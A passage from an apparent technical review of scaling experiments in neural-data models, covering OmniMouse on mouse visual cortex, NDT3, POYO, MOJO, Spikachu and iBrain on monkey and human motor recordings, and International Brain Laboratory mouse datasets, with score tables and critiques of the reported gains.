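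Cell types lie at different depths, and the microscope's signal changes with depth, so the classifier might have been detecting depth alone. To check this, the researchers built a second classifier that received only the depth of each cell. Adding the readout weights improved it significantly. In companion studies on the same mouse, the weights also helped predict the shapes of some neurons' dendrites (the branches that receive signals) and which neurons had synapses with each other, beyond what their physical closeness would explain.

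An accuracy of 32% leaves most of the variation in cell type unexplained. Still, the model had no anatomical data, so some information about structure can be recovered from activity alone. This is mildly encouraging for proposals to emulate a brain without copying its wiring. However, the model covers only part of the visual system, in mice that passively watched a screen.

### How OmniMouse varied data and model size

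Willeke and colleagues trained networks of about 5, 20 and 80 million parameters on each of five nested sets of 8, 16, 32, 64 and 323 sessions. They also trained networks of about 1 and 300 million parameters on all 323 sessions, for a total of 17 combinations of model and data.

Their training schedule avoids the problem that misled Kaplan and colleagues about language models. They held the learning rate constant for at least 250,000 steps, saving a copy of the network every 20,000, and then trained each copy for another 10,000 steps while the learning rate fell to nearly zero. Each point on their plots of performance against computation therefore comes from a run that completed its learning rate decay.

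All the models were tested on the same held-out recordings from seven mice, five from the 2023 Sensorium contest and two from the 2022 contest. The main test measured how well they predicted neural activity from different combinations of past activity, the activity of neighbouring neurons and the film the mice watched. A separate test measured how well they decoded gaze, pupil size and running speed from neural activity.

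The main text of the paper describes forecasting as prediction from one second of past neural activity, but a note in the appendix indicates that the model also receives the behavioural traces, which cover its whole two-second window. The input would then include the mouse's running speed and pupil size during the second that the model has to predict, so a forecast from past data alone would probably score lower.

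With eight sessions of data, the 5-million-parameter OmniMouse beat four older models on every task they supported except running speed, where it scored 0.44, against 0.47 for POYO+ and 0.51 for CEBRA, a method that compresses neural activity and looks up similar moments in the training data. In forecasting, OmniMouse scored 0.18 and MtM scored 0.12, but the comparison is somewhat uneven because MtM did not receive the behavioural traces.

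### Gains from more sessions

The 5-million-parameter model is the only one with printed scores for both the smallest and the largest dataset. The results in between appear only as curves. Going from 8 to 323 sessions is

log₂(323 / 8) = 5.33 doublings

and dividing each gain by 5.33 gives the average slope:

| Task | 8 sessions | 323 sessions | Gain | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.007 |
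| Forecasting with film | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| Prediction from 256 neighbours | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Prediction from 256 neighbours with film | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| Decoding gaze | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| Decoding pupil size | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.015 |
| Decoding running speed | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.024 |

(All scores are single-trial correlations.)

The scores are printed to two decimal places, so each gain could be off by up to 0.01. For prediction from neighbours alone, the slope could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.007. Random variation between training runs is smaller than most of the gains. In a related test on contest data, repeated runs of the 5-million-parameter model differed by about 0.003 to 0.005.

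These improvements are modest for a fortyfold increase in data. In the best case among the neural predictions, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.35. The square of the correlation is the share of single-trial variance that a suitably scaled prediction would explain, so that share rose from about 7% to 12%. If the trend continued, raising the correlation by a further 0.015 would take another 323 sessions.

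The table also shows that much of the network's gain from the additional sessions came from making better use of the film. With eight training sessions, adding the film to the activity of 256 neighbours raised the score by only 0.02, from 0.25 to 0.27. With 323 sessions, the film added 0.07. In forecasting, its contribution grew from 0.07 to 0.10.

A likely reason is that the video network started from random weights and had to learn vision from the mouse recordings alone. Every session could contribute to that because all the films go through the same video network. The correlations between particular neurons transfer less well, since each session has its own neurons. A video network pretrained on ordinary film might have achieved part of the improvement without any more brain recordings, but Willeke and colleagues did not test this.

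### Gains from larger models

On the full set of 323 sessions, the five model sizes scored as follows:

| Model | Forecasting | Forecasting with film | Neighbours | Neighbours with film | Gaze | Pupil size | Running speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 5M | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 20M | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
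| 80M | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 300M | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Scores improved with model size up to 80 million parameters, then levelled off. The largest model beat the 80-million-parameter one on only one task, by 0.01, and was slightly worse at decoding running speed. Even below 80 million parameters, size made little difference to predictions that used the film. With neighbours and film, the smallest model scored 0.35 and a model about 50 times larger scored 0.37. Forecasting gained more from size, rising from 0.18 to 0.25.

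Data and model size are not interchangeable. The 1-million-parameter model trained on all 323 sessions and the 5-million-parameter model trained on eight both scored 0.18 at forecasting. When given neighbouring neurons and the film, the smaller model scored 0.35 and the larger one 0.27.

Willeke and colleagues describe behaviour decoding as the task with the most promising scaling. In their plots, performance improved smoothly with computation and showed some sign of levelling off at the largest model size. The average score over the three behaviours rose more than any neural score, from 0.69 at 5 million parameters to 0.77 at 80 million. But three quarters of that rise came from running speed, mostly from a jump from 0.57 to 0.73 between 5 and 20 million parameters. Gaze and pupil size improved by only 0.04 and 0.02. None of the three improved between 80 and 300 million parameters.

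The researchers note that the networks had not finished learning to decode behaviour, so longer training might have helped the largest one. The choice of training tasks may be part of the reason. Only 13 of the 119 masks have behaviour as the target, and only one of those matches the test condition, in which all the neurons are visible for the full two seconds. The software picks masks at random with equal probability, so the network was trained to decode behaviour on roughly one step in nine.

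Larger models also did not gain an extra advantage on harder tasks, whereas in language they often do. Willeke and colleagues made the tasks harder by giving the models less past activity or fewer neighbouring neurons, down to 16. All the models got worse, but the gap between large and small ones stayed about the same.

### Are the models data-limited?

Willeke and colleagues conclude that their models are limited by data, whereas progress in AI usually comes from larger models. This contrast is weaker than they suggest, because language models have been short of data too, although their developers could collect more. Chinchilla beat a model four times its size because it trained on more text.

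OmniMouse-80M had about 1,300 neural measurements per shared parameter, while Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio, 150 billion tokens would be enough to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters, yet OmniMouse stopped benefiting from more parameters at 1 or 2% of that size. One calcium measurement evidently contains much less new information than one word, because it is noisy and overlaps heavily with the measurements just before it and those from neighbouring cells.

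The plateau between 80 and 300 million parameters is good evidence that a larger network no longer helps. Willeke and colleagues also report that some loss curves showed overfitting, with test performance getting worse as training continued. This points to a shortage of data, because a network that had only reached the noise limit should level off without getting worse.

The plateau may have other causes. The published settings list one learning rate for all five model sizes, although larger networks often train better with a lower one. They also describe only one video network, so the part that extracts features from the film apparently stayed the same size while the main layers grew about 180-fold. This may be why model size mattered so little on the tasks with film.

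There is strong evidence that more data still helps for the smaller datasets. All three model sizes improved on every task each time the training set grew. The larger models needed a minimum number of sessions to overtake the smaller ones, and their lead then grew as sessions were added. Both results are expected of data-limited networks.

Nobody has trained OmniMouse on more than 323 sessions. Willeke and colleagues say that the 80-million-parameter models continued to improve beyond 100 sessions on the tasks with film. But they trained no models on between 64 and 323 sessions, a gap that covers 2.3 of the 5.3 doublings in session count. Performance that levelled off at 150 sessions could produce the same two results as performance that was still improving at 323. Runs with 128 and 256 sessions could distinguish these cases, and other groups can now do them. Enigma's *OmniMouse Dataset*,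 a page from the Stanford project behind the model, offers all the recordings for download, and Enigma Project's *OmniMouse-80M* links to trained networks of all five sizes.

Correlations that aren't corrected for noise don't show how much the models could still improve. A noise-corrected score would at least show how much of the film-driven response the models still fail to predict.

So the models were data-limited at 64 sessions, and probably still are at 323. The scores are not evidence for or against the researchers' suggestion that larger datasets might bring sudden new abilities.

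### What the additional sessions contain

The scaling curves are based on session counts, but many of the added sessions came from the same animals. The smallest training set has eight sessions from eight mice. The full set has 323 sessions from 73 mice, or more than four per mouse. The sessions are unevenly distributed, with more than 100 of them from ten mice. According to Enigma's *Subsets and references*, two earlier projects contributed 75 sessions each, one from 12 mice and the other from 14. The MICrONS mouse contributed 12 sessions.

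The number of sessions grew by a factor of 40, but the number of mice grew only by a factor of nine, or 3.2 doublings. The gain of 0.08 for neighbours with film is 0.015 per doubling of sessions but 0.025 per doubling of mice. The experiment can't show which number matters more. If the network most needs to learn differences between animals, 323 sessions from 323 mice might have produced a steeper curve.

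Some of the additional data came from the test animals. Four of the seven evaluation mice have one session in every training set. The other three have several, and their share of sessions grew with the dataset. Part of the measured gain may come from more recordings of the same brains, possibly including some of the same cells. Separate scores for the four single-session mice would show how much the model gained from other animals alone, but the published scores combine all seven.

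The added sessions may also contain too little new information. The mice watched clips from cinema films and sports videos, photographs, and artificial patterns such as gratings and moving dots. Willeke and colleagues suspect that these stimuli are not varied enough. As the dataset grew, the advantage of the 80-million-parameter model over the 20-million one increased faster on tasks without film than on tasks with it, possibly because the additional film data contained less new information. The behaviour was even less varied, consisting of spontaneous running, eye movements and changes in pupil size while the mice's heads were fixed in place.

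The number of neurons is uncertain. Willeke and colleagues report over 2.3 million in one version of the paper and 3.1 million in the version for the International Conference on Learning Representations. Both versions describe the same 73 mice, 323 sessions and 150 billion tokens, and their tables of results are identical, so the difference does not affect the scaling curves.

Neither version explains the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that some cells were recorded more than once. On the project's website, Willeke and colleagues describe 3.1 million "segmented neurons", meaning cells that the software picked out in each recording, so this count would include every repeat. The lower figure might leave out some repeats or reflect a stricter test for what counts as a neuron. The website's total also covers 78 mice and 328 sessions, five more of each than the training set, but five sessions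 of at most about 11,000 neurons each could not account for a difference of 800,000.

The number of identity parameters in the network also fits 3.1 million neurons better than 2.3 million. With 3.1 million neurons, the 150 billion measurements come to about 48,000 per neuron and roughly 300 to 700 hours of recording in total, compared with 400 to 1,000 hours for 2.3 million.

### Transfer to new mice

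All seven evaluation mice are in every training set, so the scaling curves show how additional sessions improve predictions for animals the network has already trained on, not for new ones. The paper's best evidence on new animals is a test on the five mice from the 2023 Sensorium contest whose test responses the organisers had withheld. Willeke and colleagues froze OmniMouse-80M, fitted only the neuron and animal vectors to these mice, and predicted their responses to film.

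They compared this with 5-million-parameter models that had trained only on the contest's own data, from ten mice:

| Model | Training data for the shared network | Natural film | Unfamiliar stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winner (several networks averaged) | Contest data | 0.291 | 0.221 |
| OmniMouse-5M | Contest data | 0.295 | 0.263 |
| OmniMouse-80M, frozen | 323 sessions | 0.313 | 0.274 |
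| OmniMouse-5M, average of five | Contest data | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| OmniMouse-80M, frozen, average of five | 323 sessions | 0.327 | 0.288 |

A single pretrained model beat a single model without the extra data by 0.018 on natural film and 0.011 on unfamiliar stimuli. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five models, as contest entrants often do, the advantage disappeared. The best result of all, 0.332 on film and 0.296 on unfamiliar stimuli, came from an average of five small models that had trained only on the contest data and only to predict neurons from film and behaviour. (The paper's summary table gives OmniMouse-80M a score of 0.30 on unfamiliar stimuli. The detailed results have 0.288 for that model, and the 0.30 appears to belong to the small ones.)

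The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the pretrained network was larger and frozen, while the small ones could adapt completely. Averaging may also help the frozen models less, because if all five share the same core, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Even so, using about thirty times as many sessions helped very little for these five mice.

This result looks weaker than that of Wang and colleagues, whose core from eight mice cut the data needed from a new mouse by half or more. The two are compatible if pretraining helps most when a new recording is short. Wang and colleagues found this reduction when they restricted the new data to a fraction of an hour, whereas Willeke and colleagues used all the training data the contest released for each mouse. Nobody has repeated the experiment with 4 to 76 minutes of data using cores from 8, 64 and 323 sessions,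 which would show whether a larger pool reduces how much recording is needed from a new animal.

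## Controlled scaling experiments in the motor cortex of monkeys and people

The largest controlled scaling experiment with implanted electrodes used NDT3, a network that Ye and colleagues pretrained on about 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and six people. Most of its tests use animals and people absent from the pretraining data, whereas the OmniMouse scaling curves come from mice in the training data. The NDT3 tests also measure how well the network decodes movement, while most of the OmniMouse tests measure how well the model predicts neural activity. Scores below are R² unless stated otherwise.

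### The first pooled models

In 2023, Ye and colleagues used NDT2 to test which kinds of additional recordings help most. They chose five test sessions in which a monkey called Indy reached for random targets on a screen, and gave the model only five minutes of each. They then pretrained separate copies of the network on about 20,000 seconds of other data, 67 times the amount from each test session. One copy was trained on Indy's other sessions, one on recordings from a second monkey doing the same task, and one on recordings from different reaching tasks. The three sets were the same size, so the comparison isolates the effect of the kind of data.

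All three kinds of data gave better results than training on the five minutes alone, but their ranking depended on how the laboratory had processed the spikes. With unsorted spikes, Indy's other sessions were the most useful and raised the score above 0.7. With spikes sorted into units, the second monkey's data were about as useful as Indy's own. This is likely because sorted units, unlike electrodes, have no fixed order, so the network's input changes as much between days in the same monkey as it does between monkeys.

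POYO, from the same year, learns a vector for each unit, so the order of its inputs doesn't matter. Mao, Krishna and colleagues later trained it with and without pretraining under the same conditions in *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (2026). On five new sessions from a monkey already in the pretraining data, POYO averaged 0.75 when trained from scratch on each session and 0.82 when pretrained and fine-tuned.

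### How NDT3 varied data and model size

To measure how such gains grow with data, Ye and colleagues pretrained NDT3 on sets of 1.5, 25, 70, 200 and 2,000 hours. Each set contained all the data in the smaller ones. The largest has 1,750 hours, which they round up, so it is nearly nine times the size of the 200-hour set, or 3.1 doublings.

They trained networks with 45 million parameters on all of these sets, and networks with 350 million on the two largest. NDT3 has no parameters for individual neurons, so these figures cover essentially the whole model, unlike the sizes in the names of the OmniMouse networks. Training the large network on the full data took about 20,000 hours of computing on an A100, a data-centre processor, while training the small one on 200 hours of recordings took 480 hours of computing.

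The tests used eight datasets, four from monkeys and four from people with implants. The monkeys reached for targets, moved their fingers, grasped objects or kept an unstable cursor balanced. The people attempted to move one or two cursors, grip with a given force, or reach and grasp with a robot arm. For each dataset, the researchers fine-tuned the models on several fractions of the data, which produced 31 combinations of task and data size. They fine-tuned more than 2,000 models because they tried three learning rates and at least three random starting points in each case.

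None of the test monkeys were in any pretraining set. Only the largest set included people who supplied three of the four human datasets. This overlap should have favoured the 2,000-hour models on those three tasks, but Ye and colleagues found no particular benefit there.

### Gains from 1.5 to 2,000 hours

Averaged over the 31 combinations, NDT3 without pretraining beat both NDT2 and the Wiener filter, a standard linear decoder. Pretraining on as little as 1.5 hours of data raised the average. The 45-million-parameter networks improved further with 200 hours, but increasing that to 2,000 hours brought no further improvement. The 350-million-parameter network pretrained on 2,000 hours had the best average.

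Few of these differences are statistically reliable. Ye and colleagues compared every pair of models, correcting for the number of comparisons. The largest model, when trained on the most data, beat every other pretrained NDT3 model except the one of the same size trained on 200 hours. The extra 1,550 hours therefore produced no significant gain for the larger network either. Ye and colleagues call the gains over the other models significant in the main text, but their appendix gives the threshold as p < 0.06 rather than the usual 0.05.

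In the main text, Ye and colleagues report no significant difference between any other pair of pretrained models, including the small networks trained on 1.5 and 200 hours. The gain from that 130-fold increase in data could therefore be due to chance. They suspect that 31 combinations were too few to detect small differences. After adding the 25-hour and 70-hour models, they also warn that average scores may be only noisily related to the amount of pretraining data.

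The pattern differs from the one in mice. OmniMouse improved with more sessions at every model size tested, but stopped improving when the network grew beyond 80 million parameters. With NDT3, nine times as much data did not improve the small network, but enlarging the network did help when it was trained on the full dataset. The small network was therefore limited by its size at 2,000 hours of data. It isn't clear what limits the large network, because Ye and colleagues didn't train a larger one.

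One possible reason for the contrast is that the models store recording-specific information in different places. OmniMouse stores it in hundreds of millions of identity parameters, which increase in number as the dataset grows. NDT3 has to store it all in the shared network, so unrelated recordings compete for the same weights.

A separate test during pretraining supports this explanation. The researchers trained every model on 1.5 hours of data from a group of reaching sessions, mostly from one monkey, and scored it on other data from the same sessions. Adding 200 hours from at least ten other monkeys did not improve performance over the 1.5 hours alone. Adding 200 hours from the test monkey's other experiments improved it slightly. With 2,000 hours of mixed data, the 45-million-parameter network performed worse than with 200. The larger network avoided this decline, but did no better than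 a small network given 200 hours from the test monkey.

### The advantage disappears after 90 minutes

Pretraining helped most when there was little data from the test task. With more data, models trained from scratch caught up, and the difference vanished by about 1.5 hours of data, which a laboratory can record in a few sessions. Ye and colleagues point out that this pretraining is weak by the standards of computer vision or language processing.

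Scores continued to rise when the researchers added more than 1.5 hours of task data, so the models had not yet learned everything they could from the neurons' activity. The 2,000 hours of data from other sources did not provide this additional information.

The average also combines very different results across tasks. More pretraining data clearly helped with the balancing task and with the control of two cursors. It made little difference to the three datasets from FALCON, a public benchmark for brain–computer interfaces, or to self-paced reaching, where a model trained from scratch was competitive at every data size. On the grip-force and cursor-clicking tasks, the largest model did badly when it had only a few minutes of data. Ye and colleagues attribute this to instability when adjusting 350 million parameters on so few examples.

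They left one further task out of the average, decoding handwriting from a person's attempted pen strokes, because its output is a sequence of letters. Pretraining did not help with this task, and fine-tuning seemed to make the results worse. But Mao and colleagues found a benefit on the simpler task of recognizing single characters. Their network classified 97.7% of characters correctly after pretraining on monkey data and 95.3% without pretraining. A group's conclusion about scaling could therefore depend heavily on which task it tested.

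### The two-neuron argument

A model always needs some local data, as the NDT3 paper shows with its example of a left neuron and a right neuron. The model can learn from other animals how fast such neurons fire and how noisy they are, but not which is which in a new animal.

Some made-up firing rates show how much local data this takes. Suppose each neuron fires 10 times a second when the arm moves in its preferred direction and 5 times a second otherwise. The model watches one leftward movement and counts k_A spikes from neuron A and k_B from neuron B. If spikes follow the Poisson formula, the odds that A is the left neuron are

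odds = (10 / 5)^(k_A − k_B) = 2^(k_A − k_B)

Each spike that A fires beyond B's count doubles the odds that A is the left neuron. If it is, A will fire about five more spikes than B in one second, which gives odds of 32 to 1. A well-trained model therefore needs about a second of labelled movement to tell the two neurons apart. Before that second, the odds are even, no matter how many hours of recordings from other animals the model has trained on.

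The argument shows that a decoder needs some minimum amount of local data, but not how much. In this example, it needs very little. A real recording has 100 or more channels, each with its own preferred direction, firing rate and noise, so a decoder has far more to learn. Pretraining can still save a lot of calibration time by teaching the decoder everything else. Pretraining's advantage disappeared at 1.5 hours in the experiment, but this does not follow from the argument.

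### Other sessions, other monkeys and shuffled channels

Ye and colleagues ran several tests to find out why NDT3 gained so little from other animals' data. They fine-tuned the model on one minute of a self-paced reaching session, plus increasing amounts of data from either the same monkey's other sessions or a second monkey doing the same task.

Adding sessions from the same monkey helped a lot, even after large-scale pretraining. Adding sessions from the second monkey helped only a model trained from scratch. The pretrained model started slightly above the best score the from-scratch model reached with the second monkey's data, and adding that data did not improve it further. Ye and colleagues infer that pretraining had already taught NDT3 whatever it could learn from other monkeys for this task, and that data from other monkeys can help only a little.

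Recordings from a second monkey come from different neurons, and their channels are also in an unrelated order. To test the effect of order alone, the researchers went back to the same monkey's sessions and rearranged the channels so that the test session no longer matched the rest. They did this in three ways:

- They shuffled all the channels at random. The monkey's other sessions then became no more useful than those of a different monkey.
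- They shifted every channel by 16 places, which is half of one 32-channel token. This did as much damage as the complete shuffle.
- They shuffled whole tokens but kept the 32 channels within each token together. The model recovered some of the benefit.

The rearranged recordings contain the same neurons and information as the originals. Anyone who knew about the 16-place shift could undo it with a line of code, but fine-tuning did not teach the network to do so. The failure therefore comes from NDT3's design, which ties its first layer of weights to each channel's position within a token. It is consistent with the NDT2 result on sorted spikes, where the lack of a fixed order made a monkey's own sessions about as useful as another monkey's.

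The test shows that scrambling the order is enough to cause the whole loss. But it can't show how well a network that ignored order would transfer between monkeys, because a new monkey also has different neurons. POYO is such a network, and pretraining modestly improves its performance on a new monkey, as described below.

### Reach directions missing from training

The researchers also tested whether NDT3 could decode movements absent from the fine-tuning data. In one session, a monkey pushed against a fixed handle in one of eight directions, and the force moved a cursor. They fine-tuned the model on three directions and tested it on the other five.

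For comparison, they built a simple decoder that assumes movement directions form a circle in neural activity. It compresses the 96 channels to ten dimensions, then to the two that best separate the three trained directions, and fits a linear filter to the result. Its predictions were poor in detail but pointed roughly the right way even for the five untrained directions.

NDT3 trained from scratch instead predicted the nearest trained direction. With 2,000 hours of pretraining, it did slightly better on directions between the trained ones but still failed on those outside their range. It behaved like a classifier choosing from known movements. Ye and colleagues found the same failure in further tests on two monkeys, with only two trained directions. A linear filter fitted to all the channels also failed in these tests, so the simple decoder had succeeded because of the compression, not because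 it was linear.

The likely cause is that most laboratory behaviour is stereotyped. If a monkey makes the same eight movements thousands of times, a model can score well by recognising which of the eight is under way, without learning the more general relation between neurons and movement. More hours of the same kind of data would not change this. That is a problem for emulation, because an emulated brain would have to produce behaviour that nobody had recorded.

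NDT3 performed better under milder changes. Models that did better under the conditions used for fine-tuning also tended to do better when tested an hour later, with the arm in a different posture, or with a spring resisting the fingers. Pretraining also made models less dependent on the timing of trials. When the researchers fine-tuned models on data cut into trials and tested them on a continuous stream, the models without pretraining did worse than a constant guess, while the performance of the pretrained ones dropped much less.

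The gains extended to brain areas outside motor cortex. They were large in somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position, and smaller in two areas involved in tracking a target with the eyes. Ye and colleagues are cautious about the eye-tracking result because the target moved in only four directions, so the improvement could again have come from the model picking from a list.

### Is the limit in the data or in the method?

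Ye and colleagues leave this open. Each dataset may have many peculiar features that a model cannot learn from other datasets. Or the fault may lie in their choice of architecture, their pretraining settings, or the lack of a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For example, the inner layers of NDT3 are narrower than is usual in transformers, and Ye and colleagues suggest that wider ones might make larger models more effective. They are firmer in the abstract of the published version, where they write that scaling this type of transformer "seems unlikely to resolve" the problems of varying sensors and stereotyped behaviour. That claim covers only this type of transformer, so a different design might still resolve them.

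The evidence conflicts on which design is better. Ye and colleagues rebuilt POYO's input stage inside NDT3 and found that it did worse than their patches of channels, though they warn that their version may understate POYO's performance. Mao and colleagues trained NDT3 with its original code on their own collection of public recordings and found that it did worse than POYO. Each group's results favored the design it preferred. Neither test compares the released 2,000-hour NDT3 with a POYO pretrained on the same data.

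### Pretraining on one monkey's neighbours

Four model designs have been tested in nearly the same way, because several groups use a public dataset of reaching movements from monkeys C, J, M and T. The groups pretrain on recordings that include monkeys C, J and M, then adapt the model to monkey T. In the centre-out task, the monkey reaches from the middle of the workspace to one of a few fixed targets. In the random-target task, the targets appear in unpredictable places.

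| Design | Centre-out, from scratch | Centre-out, pretrained | Random targets, from scratch | Random targets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikachu | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| POYO | 0.851 | 0.882 | 0.693 | 0.762 |
| MOJO, built on POYO | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.744 | 0.796 |
| RPNT | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.836 | 0.852 |

The POYO and MOJO scores come from Mao and colleagues. Their training method, MOJO, teaches a POYO-style network to reconstruct hidden spike counts as well as decode movement. RPNT, a transformer by Fang, Canfield and colleagues (*RPNT*, 2026), learns from neural activity alone before fine-tuning. The groups trained and scored their models somewhat differently, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

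Pretraining improved every design on both tasks, by between 0.02 and 0.07. Changes to the design or the training objective made at least as much difference. MOJO's extra objective raised POYO's scores by 0.03 and 0.05 without data from other sessions, about the same as pretraining did. RPNT trained from scratch on single sessions scored higher on random targets than the other three did after pretraining. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' vision model beat its predecessor by a wide margin on identical data.

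Fang and colleagues also tested transfer between places in one monkey's brain, using recordings from 17 insertions of a Neuropixels probe spread over more than a centimetre of motor and premotor cortex. After pretraining on 16 of these sites, the model scored 0.661 on the remaining site, compared with 0.636 when trained from scratch. Pretraining therefore gave only a small advantage at a new site, even though the animal and the task were the same.

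### Spikachu and the number of sessions

Spikachu has the most explicit test of scaling of the four designs. Mentzelopoulos, Asmanis and colleagues built it from simulated spiking neurons so that it could run on an implant's small power supply (*A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding*, 2025). They pretrained separate versions on 20, 49, 75 and 99 sessions from monkeys C, J and M, with the largest set totaling about 40 hours. They then fine-tuned each version on sessions from its pretraining set, on new sessions from the same monkeys, and on sessions from monkey T.

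The advantage over training from scratch grew with the number of sessions in all three cases but stayed small even with 99 sessions. On sessions from the pretraining set, fine-tuning raised the average from 0.84 to 0.88 for centre-out reaching and from 0.68 to 0.69 for random targets.

Without fine-tuning, the pooled network did worse than separate networks for each session, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.80. Mentzelopoulos and colleagues had kept it the same size as the single-session networks to save energy. It was apparently too small to handle all 99 sessions as well as separate networks could, which resembles the interference in the smaller NDT3.

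Pretraining did not improve accuracy on two datasets from other laboratories, with new monkeys and equipment. The scores were 0.56 and 0.78 with pretraining, and 0.57 and 0.79 without it. Pretraining did make training converge more than twice as fast, so a study that reported only the speed of learning would overstate how much the model had gained.

### iBrain and 7,160 hours

In *iBrain*, Chen, Wang and Yue (2026) pretrained on a larger pool of data than NDT3's, but more than half of it is intracranial EEG rather than spikes. The pool has 3,209 hours of spikes, from a public collection called the Neural Pile, and 3,950 hours of intracranial EEG. Intracranial EEG is recorded with larger electrodes on or inside the brain, mostly in people, and reflects the summed activity of many cells. Each signal has its own input layers, and both then pass through the same transformer.

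Chen and colleagues pretrained four versions of the model on 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 7,160 hours of data, split roughly equally between the two signals. They then fine-tuned each version on two monkey datasets. In MC-Maze, the monkey reaches around barriers on a screen. In Area2-Bump, electrodes record from somatosensory cortex during a task in which a handle sometimes pushes the monkey's arm.

On MC-Maze, the model scored 0.914 when trained on the most data (7,160 hours) and 0.882 when trained on the least (500 hours). On Area2-Bump, it scored 0.903 and 0.887. The increase in data is 3.84 doublings, so each doubling added an average of 0.008 on MC-Maze and 0.004 on Area2-Bump. The gains shrank after 2,000 hours.

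Adding data from the test session improved the score more than adding pretraining data. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the full model on all the labelled trials instead of half of them, the score rose by 0.018 on MC-Maze and 0.043 on Area2-Bump. The gain was about twice that from doubling the pretraining data on MC-Maze, and about ten times on Area2-Bump. It also required far less additional recording, since doubling the test-session data meant recording more trials in one session instead of thousands of additional hours.

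Chen and colleagues suggest that the curve flattens because recordings from the same person or session are repetitive, so variety grows more slowly than hours. They recommend adding subjects and tasks, not just more hours. This explanation is plausible and fits Willeke and colleagues' suspicion that their own films were not varied enough, but Chen and colleagues didn't vary diversity separately from hours.

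The size of the network is another possible cause. Chen and colleagues describe a single six-layer network, which should have roughly 5 or 6 million parameters based on its dimensions. The 45-million-parameter NDT3 stopped improving somewhere between 200 and 2,000 hours of data, and only a larger network benefited from the rest. A larger iBrain might also have continued to improve.

Another comparison makes it hard to tell which data were responsible for the model's performance. A version of iBrain pretrained on spikes alone scored 0.89 on both datasets. The joint version trained on 500 hours, only about half of them spikes, did almost as well on the first dataset and matched that score to two decimal places on the second. Either most of the 3,209 hours of spikes were redundant for these tests, or the EEG compensated for having fewer of them. If EEG can replace spikes, the network must be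 learning something general from it, such as how brain signals change over time, because EEG contains no information about individual neurons.

### Recordings without behaviour

Many neural recordings have no matching record of movement. If they were as useful for pretraining as recordings that have one, much more data would be available. Ye and colleagues tested this by pretraining 45-million-parameter versions of NDT3 on neural activity alone, then fine-tuning them to decode the balancing task. Decoding stopped improving after 25 hours of pretraining data, whereas models pretrained on both activity and behaviour kept improving up to 200 hours.

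The models' predictions of neural activity kept improving throughout, so a model that predicted neural activity better did not necessarily decode behaviour better. This may be because movement accounts for only part of what the neurons do. Learning to decode behaviour, however, also improved the predictions of neural activity.

Large-scale pretraining did not make NDT3 good at predicting neurons by outside standards, however. Ye and colleagues entered it in the Neural Latents Benchmark, which asks models to infer the firing of hidden neurons from the visible ones. The score, in bits per spike, measures how much better the predictions are than each neuron's average rate:

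| Dataset | Original NDT (2021) | NDT3 from scratch | NDT3 pretrained on 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random targets | 0.164 | 0.153 | 0.170 |
| Maze, full | 0.360 | 0.309 | 0.278 |
| Maze, large | 0.374 | 0.289 | 0.278 |
| Maze, medium | 0.308 | 0.186 | 0.194 |
| Maze, small | 0.279 | 0.185 | 0.212 |

The paper's text says that pretraining improved performance, but scores fell on the two largest maze datasets. Among the maze datasets, pretraining helped only where local data were scarce, as with decoding. On four of the five datasets, the 2021 model trained on a single session did better than a network trained on 2,000 hours. NDT3 was designed for decoding, so a model built for this task might gain more from the same data.

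Mao and colleagues obtained a similar result with MOJO. When only 10 to 50% of the pretraining data had behavioural labels, adding the unlabelled remainder improved decoding in the pretraining sessions, but not in new sessions after fine-tuning. More labelled data did improve decoding in new sessions, at least when the researchers froze the network and fitted only the vectors for the new units and session. They suggest that the unlabelled data made the network rely more on unit vectors specific to the pretraining sessions, which are useless in new ones.

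Unlabelled data from the new session was more valuable. In one of monkey T's sessions, Mao and colleagues fine-tuned MOJO with up to 32 unlabelled trials and two labelled ones, and it reached more than 60% of the score it achieved with all the labels. With four labelled trials, it passed 75%.

MOJO still needed some labels from the new session. Without them, it performed at or near chance, even for a monkey in the pretraining data. This is consistent with the two-neuron example, in which unlabelled activity can reveal that two neurons take turns firing, but not which of them goes with leftward movement.

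The labels also have to come from the right animal and cover enough behaviour. In a harder test, Mao and colleagues had the model decode deliberate reaches using labels only from moments outside the cued trials, when the monkey was probably fidgeting. These moments usually made up less than 1% of a session. The model's scores averaged 0.52 on two new sessions from a monkey it had trained on, but ranged from −0.07 to 0.29 on six sessions from monkey T.

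## Experiments and a benchmark across many mouse brain regions

NDT3's training data came from both monkeys and people and covered many tasks, so its results can't show which differences between recordings made the extra hours less useful. Recordings from the International Brain Laboratory (IBL), a collaboration between neuroscience laboratories, allow a cleaner comparison because every mouse learns the same task and the laboratories use the same equipment, protocols and software. Sessions differ mainly in the animal and the position of the probes.

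In the task, a striped patch appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to bring it to the centre and earn water. The contrast varies, so the patch is sometimes hard to see. Within blocks of trials, the patch appears on one side 80% of the time, so an attentive mouse can guess the side. Cameras film the paws, whiskers and tongue while Neuropixels probes record hundreds of neurons at once.

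Researchers have run scaling experiments on two IBL datasets. In the repeated-site dataset, ten laboratories aimed probes at the same five regions in 83 mice. The Brainwide Map has 688 probe insertions in 139 mice and covers 276 regions, so two of its sessions may share no regions.

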